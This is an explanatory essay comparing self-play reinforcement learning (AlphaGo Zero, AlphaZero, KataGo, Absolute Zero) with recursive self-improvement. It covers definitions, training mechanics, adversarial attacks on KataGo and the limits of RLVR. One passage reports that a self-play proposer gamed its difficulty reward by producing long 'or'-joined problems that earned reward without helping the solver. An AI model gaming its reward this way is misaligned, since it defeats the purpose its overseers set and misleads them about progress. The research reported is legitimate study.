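# Whether self-improvement in narrow reinforcement-learning agents differs in kind from a system rewriting its own code

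## What is being compared: agents that learn and programs that rewrite themselves

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is any process in which a computer system helps make itself better at something. Researchers use the term for quite different processes. A program that plays Go can play many games against copies of itself, adjust its many internal numbers according to which moves led to wins, and become a stronger player. The instructions for adjusting those numbers stay as its programmers wrote them, and so does the goal of winning. Another program might edit some of its own instructions and continue running with the changes. If it edits the instructions it uses to look for edits, its next search may go better than its last.

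Whether these processes differ in degree or in kind matters for forecasts of AI progress. In self-play, a system produces its own practice by competing with copies of itself or setting them tasks. This kind of training has a strong record, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. In self-rewriting, a system changes the program code by which it acts or improves itself. If self-play is an early form of self-rewriting, its record is some evidence about how fast self-rewriting systems could advance, but if the two have little in common, the record is mostly evidence about games.

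### The parts of a learning system

The Go program learns by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earn more reward. Researchers call such a system an agent and its mapping from situations to actions a policy. In Go, the situations are board positions, the actions are moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

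The policy usually sits in a neural network, and the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour are its weights. A learning rule turns experience into changed weights. One step of a simple learning rule looks like this:

θ′ = θ + η·g

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the new ones. The term g is an estimate, based on recent games, of the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected reward, and η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this update many times. The weights and g change with each repetition, but the method for calculating g stays the same.

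The system also needs an evaluator, which determines what counts as better. In Go the evaluator is the rules of the game; elsewhere it may be a suite of software tests, a mathematical proof or a person. Ordinary program code surrounds these parts, running the games, storing the results and calling the network when a move is due. When the network is a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, the surrounding code is called a scaffold, or harness. It consists of the model's prompts, its tools and the control flow that determines when the model runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes harness editing as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because an agent can inspect and edit its own harness.

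Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights but not the learning rule, the evaluator or the surrounding code. Changing the weights can still change everything the program does, much as new figures in a spreadsheet change every total while the formulas stay the same. Self-play complicates this because the opponent is a copy of the learner, so practice gets harder as the learner gets stronger, even though nobody changes the learning rule or the code.

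Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give separate symbols to the parts of a self-improving system. S is the system's lasting state, which consists of its computing substrate, its stored memories, skills and tools, and its weights. An updater U proposes changes based on recent experience, an evaluator J guides the choice among them, and applying the chosen change to S produces the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning fits this scheme with U and J held constant, and usually with a single proposed change that is applied without being compared to alternatives. Once a system can alter U or J, a description of its progress has to cover U and J as well as S.

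### Good's machine designers and Yampolskiy's classes

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

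*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats that argument as one about feedback in technological development. The feedback could run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no program has to edit its own code. The narrower idea of a program rewriting itself came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who in 2001 and 2007 reserved it for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. According to Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, by 2008 Yudkowsky was using it for an AI that rewrites the cognitive algorithm it is running on.

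In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three classes: self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification changes a program's code without making the program better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to evade detection software while their underlying algorithm stays the same. Code that edits itself is therefore not new, and self-editing is not by itself a sign of improvement.

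In Yampolskiy's scheme, self-improvement improves software as measured by some well-understood score. The standard examples are genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the higher-scoring ones and vary them to get the next batch. Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns because the easy gains come early, and borrows Yudkowsky's description of a system in which one component optimises a different one. In a reinforcement learner, those components would be the learning rule and the weights.

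Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) "fundamentally different" because such a system "gets better at getting better". Each version should be better than the original at producing the next one, and the system might replace its whole algorithm several times. Because so little of the first program might survive, Yampolskiy suggests that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", which avoids having to define the "self". A system that acquires more memory of a type it already has will run better but is no better at improving itself, so to qualify it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

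Yampolskiy's reason also includes the claim that, in theory, a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns altogether, and its improvements would grow more substantial with time. This is a much stronger claim than that a system can work on its own means of improvement, as one of Yampolskiy's own examples shows. A supercompiler is a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, and it can be given its own source code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make it about 20 per cent more efficient and the second about 3 per cent, and that further passes would soon gain nothing, even though the supercompiler is rewriting the code it uses to rewrite programs.

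### Stricter and looser definitions

Several surveys published in 2026 keep the requirement that improvement feed back on itself but drop the promise about returns. The most exact is *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which centres on robotics. It calls an agent self-improving if the agent uses experience from its own tasks to change its own parts, or the virtual environment in which it practises, and keeps the changes that help. For strict recursive self-improvement, a change must also reach the improvement process: the code that calculates rewards, the generators that set practice tasks, the training pipeline, or the verifiers that accept and reject changes. A system that meets this condition is still only a candidate. To show that the recursion is real, an experimenter has to compare the changed process with a frozen copy of the old one and find that the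 changed process produces the better next improvement. Without this control, nobody can tell whether the new process helped or the old one would have found the same gain.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. Ordinary learning may repeatedly update memories, skills or weights, but it does so under a fixed rule. In the survey's definition, self-improvement is recursive when a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeatedly generate programs, score them and keep the good ones. Although both systems output code, the survey classes them as precursors to recursive self-improvement because their outer rules for proposing, scoring and selecting programs remain largely fixed. By this test, whether a system changes code or weights matters less than whether the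 change affects how it makes later changes.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the evaluator than Dong and colleagues do. They separate bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which changes the system and also "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with no fixed external anchor. The two groups could therefore classify the same system differently. If a coding agent rewrote its own method of finding improvements while the same outside benchmark scored every version, Dong and colleagues could count it as recursive if it beat its frozen copy, because its changes reach the improvement process. Chen and colleagues would call it bounded, because the benchmark is a fixed external anchor. Comparing an old process with a new one also requires a score that applies to both, which a system with no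 anchor at all might not supply. Recursive self-improvement is rare on either definition. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed study bounded self-refinement, and Dong and colleagues found few systems that make a recursive update.

Outside the survey literature, the term "recursive self-improvement" is often used much more broadly. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote about researchers using AI tools to help them build better AI. He conceded that this was not an AI system autonomously updating its own code, but still called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term for AI systems helping to train their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with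 full autonomy. The company said it had not reached that point. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects dozens of related definitions, including a distinction by Jack Clark of Anthropic between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity gains begin to compound.

The looser uses are closer to Good's than they may look, since he also wrote about machines that help design other machines. But they can count any assistance as recursion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects that AI doing a growing share of AI research does not demonstrate a sustained process in which each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. Better tools can speed up a laboratory once without causing any further acceleration.

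### Two senses of "differs in kind"

These definitions answer two separate questions, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One possible difference in kind is in what the system can change. Training can change the Go program's weights but not its learning rule, whereas a self-rewriting program may be able to change both. What a system can change depends on how it is built, and someone who can read the code and watch the system run can usually find out.

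The difference may instead be in how ability grows over time. One system's gains may shrink to nothing, while another's hold steady or get larger. Settling this requires measurements over many rounds of improvement, or a model of what those measurements would show, because reading the code is not enough.

Neither kind of difference guarantees the other. The supercompiler works on its own code, yet its gains run out, and progress could accelerate across an entire industry in which no program edits itself. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, say they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to know whether to expect faster advances in AI capabilities, a question that can be asked without mentioning source code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models the whole system of AI research and development, including people.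 In that model, a highly autonomous process can contribute little if its output fails evaluation or is never used in the next system, while a process involving many people can pass on most of its gains.

A program can get better at improving itself while its gains shrink. Suppose each round of rewriting makes a program 10 per cent better at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements become 20 per cent harder to find. Each gain is then about 8 per cent smaller than the one before. An argument from self-rewriting to an intelligence explosion therefore needs a further premise about returns. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, which Cunningham quotes as the "proportionality thesis". It says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Someone can accept that a program has rewritten its own improver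 and still reject that thesis.

Even careful writers switch between the two. Yampolskiy's conference paper *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* describes recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working software known to exist. It then credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it and reports that one of them could already solve complex tasks. These statements are easier to reconcile if Schmidhuber's programs could alter their own learning procedures but had not shown the sustained, growing gains that Yampolskiy expected of recursive self-improvement.

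### Five questions for any case

Five questions bring out these differences in a particular system, whichever definition of recursion one prefers.

1. What changes? It may be the weights, stored memories, the scaffold, the learning rule or the evaluator. It also matters whether the change lasts. Gong and colleagues set apart "local improvement", in which an agent revises its behaviour within one episode and keeps nothing afterwards.

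2. What makes the change? A fixed algorithm may do it, or the system itself, or another model, or people. Yampolskiy speaks of direct recursive self-improvement when the system is responsible for all of its modifications, and of indirect when people or other systems share the work.

3. What stays fixed? Every improvement loop described so far has a fixed part, meaning everything that the loop itself cannot change. Yampolskiy leaves open whether some code, such as the encoded goals or a verification module, has to pass unaltered from one generation to the next, like the stretches of DNA that related species have in common.

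4. What judges the result? Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, at the strong end to a model's assessment of its own work at the weak end. They observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking.

5. Does a change improve later changes? A higher score at the task does not answer this. As Niu and colleagues note, the agent that scores highest today may not be the one whose successors turn out strongest, so an experimenter has to look at what each version goes on to produce.

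## AlphaGo Zero: improvement by self-play under a fixed learning rule

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Its training had begun with records of human expert games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started from random weights, played only against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The result soon became part of a dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over how fast AI might advance.

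### How the network and the search improve each other

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is a board position s, together with the positions just before it, and it has two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the weights. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win.

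The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations one at a time and keeps statistics on them. Each exploration, called a simulation, starts from the current position. At every step it follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

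Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and k is a constant. U is large when P is high and the search has seldom tried the move. Early simulations therefore follow the network's probabilities, while later ones depend more on what the search has found. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the resulting v to update the averages along the path.

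In training, the search runs 1,600 simulations for each move. The share of simulations that went through each candidate move gives a second list of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, AlphaGo Zero's final ratings were 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the same network with search.

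The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move from π, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. For every position it stores s, π and z, where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's value estimate was far from the actual result. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search gave high probability. The third, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large weights to keep the network from merely memorising its training games.

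In an example with invented numbers, a position has three sensible moves, A, B and C. The network gives p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.1, a slight edge for the player to move. The search finds that A runs into trouble a few moves later, so it puts 320 of its simulations through A, 1,120 through B and 160 through C, which gives π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The program plays B and the same side eventually wins, so z = 1. The first term of the loss is 0.81 and the second about 1.14. Training might then shift p to (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and v to 0.15, which lowers the two terms to about 0.72 and 1.03. (A real update averages over 2,048 positions and changes p and v much less for each one.) When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with a higher probability for B, so it reaches B sooner and can spend more simulations on what follows.

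Better weights make the search stronger, a stronger search produces better values of π and better-played games, and training on those improves the weights again. After every 1,000 training steps, Silver and colleagues tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. Only if it won more than 55 per cent of those games did it take over generating the practice games.

### The training runs and the flattening curve

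The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, running on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind then started again from random weights, using a network with twice as many blocks of layers. This second run took about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm but had started from human games.

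The rating curves rise steeply at first and then start to flatten. In its first 36 hours, the shorter run went from playing random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. The longer run used a larger network and lasted about 13 times as long as the shorter one. It finished with a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

Some flattening follows from the loss itself. In the example above, the second term cannot fall below about 0.80, its value when p equals π. Once the network can predict the move probabilities its search will produce, the search gives it little more to learn. The training schedule may have contributed, because Silver and colleagues set the size of the updates to shrink a hundredfold during training. Perfect play also limits how strong a Go player can become, and the curves alone don't show how much each cause mattered.

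Some large gains came from people changing the network's architecture, which self-play could not do because training adjusts only the weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained several network designs on the same stored set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older design with a residual network, which has shortcut connections between its layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the separate move and value networks into one added around another 600.

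### AlphaZero: one algorithm, a separate training run for each game

Later in 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) called the more general version AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It allows for draws, does not use the symmetries of the Go board, and updates one network continually without the 400-game check. It played the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in Go.

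| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins and 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times reflect a great deal of hardware: 5,000 TPUs generated the games while 64 newer ones trained the networks.

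The same learning procedure worked in all three games. The only setting that varied was the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves, which depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game. People still had to supply each game's rules and a way to represent its board and moves, including a scheme covering 4,672 possible moves in chess.

AlphaZero did not carry over what it learned from one game to the next. DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game, starting from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A system that had become better at learning in general should have needed less practice for its second game than for its first. AlphaZero could not show such an effect because no training run built on an earlier one.

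### Why perfect rules and cheap games matter

Both programs had the exact rules built in. The search used these rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move, and recognise and score a finished game. AlphaGo Zero therefore never had to learn how moves change the board, and a simulated move in its search led to exactly the same position as it would in a real game.

Practice also required only computing time, and a bad move harmed nothing. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move come to roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. A system learning to treat patients or run a factory could not practise on that scale without a simulator, and errors in the simulator would lead to errors in what it learned.

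The rules also made every game a definite win or loss. Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a rule set for computer Go that can score any final position, because the usual human methods do not give a definite score when players stop before settling the boundaries. The network could raise z only by winning. Outside games, there is often no such definite result, and self-play for language models relies on substitutes such as running code to check an answer.

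The result of a finished game is exact, but it doesn't exactly measure how good the earlier positions were. Training labels every position in a game with the final result, so what the network learns about a mid-game position depends on how two copies of the same program played on from it. If both copies misjudge a certain kind of position in the same way, the mistake may never show up in their games.

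### What self-play left unlearned in KataGo

KataGo, an open-source program, trains much as AlphaZero does. Its main developer, David Wu, added further prediction targets, changes to the network and some hand-designed inputs, which made training far more efficient than in earlier open-source programs. KataGo is much stronger than any human player. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but only with a head start of two stones in each game (Guancha, *Given Two Stones, World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI*, 2026). The head start was worth about 17 points, according to *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo 9 Dan Overcomes KataGo* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Three games under those conditions are a rough measure, but they suggest that the gap between self-play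 programs and the best human players is fairly modest in points, even after years of further work.

Much weaker players can beat KataGo without a handicap if they know which weakness to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not read its weights. Its training algorithm was a close variant of KataGo's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves.

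The first adversary exploited the way games end. A game of Go stops when both players pass, and under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which KataGo had trained with, a player gets no credit for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, induced KataGo to pass too early, then passed in turn and won on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

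The researchers then wrote a rule into KataGo that prevented early passing, and trained a new adversary. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is far stronger than the best humans at that setting. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

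Human amateurs beat the adversary, and its method is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. KataGo still misjudged a pattern that a novice can learn to handle, despite having trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor.

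Later defences made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games began from positions with the ring attack already under way. The old adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

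Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A May 2024 version of KataGo, which had practised much more on such positions, still lost 56 per cent of games to a new ring attack while searching 65,536 positions a move. The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move. That adversary won only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096, so the defence had some value, although the ninth-round attacker did better against deep search.

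For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. They instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted adversary. They therefore regard self-play itself as a likely cause, since a program that plays only an opponent of its own strength and habits may have little reason to explore such positions.

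A later result complicates that diagnosis. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs, and the mixed network cut the attack's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent in tests on 24 games by the original adversary. Nobody had trained that adversary against the new network, so the improvement may not hold against one that is. But both networks had learned from a million human games rather than self-play, and the purely convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Perhaps human games also contain too few rings. Learning only from ordinary games between similar players, whether from human games or self-play, seems to leave the weakness in place.

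The adversary shows that an algorithm very close to KataGo's can find the weakness when it trains against a different opponent. Ordinary self-play could not switch opponents. People chose the new opponent, identified the pattern and added the missing positions to the training games.

### The five questions applied to AlphaGo Zero

Training makes lasting changes only to the network's weights. The practice games and the strength of the search change as a result, because both depend on the network. People wrote the learning rule (gradient descent), which lowers the loss in small steps, and the program supplies the training examples.

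Much of the system stays fixed during training, including the rules of Go, the loss, the search procedure, the architecture, the schedule of update sizes and all of the training code. There was one near exception. Before the second run, DeepMind used the network from the first run to retune the search settings. That network thus helped improve the search used in the second run, but only because the researchers set up the tuning outside the training loop.

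The rules of the game determine the results, which puts AlphaGo Zero near the strong end of Chen and colleagues' ranking of evaluators. The 400-game matches also test whole networks, but they measure which network plays better, not which would lead to faster learning, and AlphaZero worked without them.

It is less clear whether one improvement helps with later ones. A stronger network does produce better training targets, and progress depends on this. Silver and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier system for Atari video games, in which a network learned to imitate a search that did not use the network and so could never improve. AlphaGo Zero's search uses the network, so the search improves as the network does. Dong and colleagues count the generators of practice tasks as part of the improvement process, and a self-play opponent could qualify as one. If someone ran their frozen-copy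 comparison on AlphaGo Zero, games from the newer network would probably make better training material than games from an older one.

But the feedback changes only the examples, not the rule that turns them into new weights. The gains still shrank as the examples improved. The examples were also all from Go, and when DeepMind moved on to chess, it started again from random weights.

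## Absolute Zero: a language model that sets and solves its own coding tasks

Running a short computer program takes little compute and usually gives a definite result, two of the properties that made Go suitable for self-play. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these properties to train a language model on coding tasks that the model itself had written. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), has no opponent. The same model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A Python interpreter, which they call the executor, runs the programs and checks the answers.

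"Zero" means that this stage of training uses no human-written tasks. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights.

### How a task goes through the loop

Every task comes from a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). Hiding one of the three gives a type of task:

- Deduction: the solver sees p and i and predicts o.
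- Abduction: the solver sees p and o and looks for an input that produces o.
- Induction: the solver sees some inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes p.

To get a new deduction task, the training code shows the model a few earlier tasks and prompts it to write a different one. Suppose the model writes a program that subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest, with the input [4, 9, 2]. The executor runs it twice. It rejects any program that crashes, returns nothing, gives two different outputs or uses a package on a banned list. The example program returns 7 both times, so the training code stores the task.

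The solver now has to work out the 7 without running the program. If the same program served as an abduction task, the solver would see the 7 and have to find an input that produces it. The original list would be correct, but so would [0, 7], because the executor only compares outputs. For induction, the proposer takes a stored program and writes several more inputs and a description. The solver sees half of the examples and must write a program that also works on the other half, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails.

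A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

The proposer earns 0.875 if one of eight attempts succeeds, 0.75 if two do, and 0.5 if four do. It earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver only occasionally solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, and final accuracy was 2 per cent lower.

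A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model's single set of weights according to both rewards. As the solver improves, easy tasks stop earning the proposer a reward, so it has to write harder ones. Chae and colleagues checked this on 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and found that the later tasks were harder.

### Gains in coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of human-written coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The "coder" models below are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with extra training on code. Sizes are in billions of weights, and scores are average percentages before and after AZR training.

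| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The largest gains were in mathematics, although AZR practised only on its own coding tasks. Comparable models trained on human-written coding tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4 overall, beating the previous best for its size, 48.6, from a model trained on 57,000 human-written problems. That model was still better at mathematics alone.

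Among three coder models from one family, the larger ones gained more. On tasks like those in training, the smallest seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the other two kept improving. But the trend covers only these three models, and the Llama model, from another family, gained less than any of them.

This transfer goes beyond anything AlphaZero showed, since each of its networks learned only one game. The source of the mathematical ability is less clear. The 7-billion coder model started out worse at mathematics than the general Qwen model of the same size and finished slightly better. Some of its gain may have come from ability it already had but seldom used.

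### Later systems and longer runs

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a similar loop for up to 700 steps, training a 4-billion-parameter model only to predict programs' outputs. Accuracy rose from 14 to about 70 per cent. Progress was fast for the first 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems. It then slowed as the solver went back over stored ones, and stopped after about step 440. Late in a run with the same strict filter, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the store.

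The filter on new tasks mattered more than the reward. When Pu and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward they tried. The proposer began writing programs whose output varied between runs, and even a solver whose answers were checked correctly could not learn from them. With the filter on, the loop stayed stable even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other attempts.

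Other researchers have applied the loop to agents that answer questions by searching (*Dr. Zero*, 2026) and to spatial reasoning about images (*Spatial-Zero*, 2026). *Spatial-Zero* trained for only three rounds, too few to tell much about the long run. An early plateau also appears in R-Zero, a related system that rewards its proposer based on how much the solver's answers agree. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) links that plateau to a proposer that soon stops producing new kinds of problems.

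*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest long run among these successors. Its model practises writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The goal was to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems from a human-derived collection. For each unsolved problem, a proposer writes an easier related one for the solver to practise on.

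Bailey and colleagues found that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty eventually exploits the reward. More than 80 per cent of its problems ended up as statements joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the original problems, and the problems grew to nearly ten times the normal length. They were hard enough to earn reward but did little to help the solver. The researchers therefore added a "Guide", a copy of the starting model that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

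With the Guide, the solver was still improving after 200 rounds. By then the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could in four attempts per problem. That comparison favours the small model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a better comparison, and self-play exceeded that method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

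Bailey and colleagues also estimated where the gains would end. They fitted this curve, in which C is the number of attempts generated so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved at least once, R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the midpoint of the rise and B is the steepness. The fitted ceiling is 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, and about 7 points lower for ordinary reinforcement learning. Because a curve of this form always levels off, the fit can estimate the ceiling but cannot show that one exists.

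### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

AZR is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Several people who worked on AZR also worked on a sceptical study of RLVR, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study compared models before and after RLVR training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

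If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that before this training, the base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Its average pass@1 is 2 per cent, and its average pass@256 is over 99 per cent. If training raises the chance to 90 per cent on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

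Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised performance at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds.

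Chae and colleagues ran the test on AZR itself, using models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. AZR did better than its base model at small k and worse at large k, although the difference at large k was not statistically significant. They also argue on theoretical grounds that AZR cannot find solutions to which its base model gives zero probability. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the limit applies to solutions too rare to appear during training.

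*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) weakens the inference from pass@k. It tracks individual problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. After training, the model solved a fair number of these, but it no longer solved a larger number of problems that the base model had solved, so the total fell. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model with a 1-in-500 success rate on a problem has about a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Chance is a poorer explanation for the paper's finding that limiting the updates to a set of hard problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in pass@256 is therefore compatible with real gains on problems the base model could not solve.

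The Lean experiment supports the same conclusion. Self-play solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 problems that the ordinary reinforcement-learning run never solved. But Bailey and colleagues picked those problems because that run had failed on them, so another ordinary run might have solved some too.

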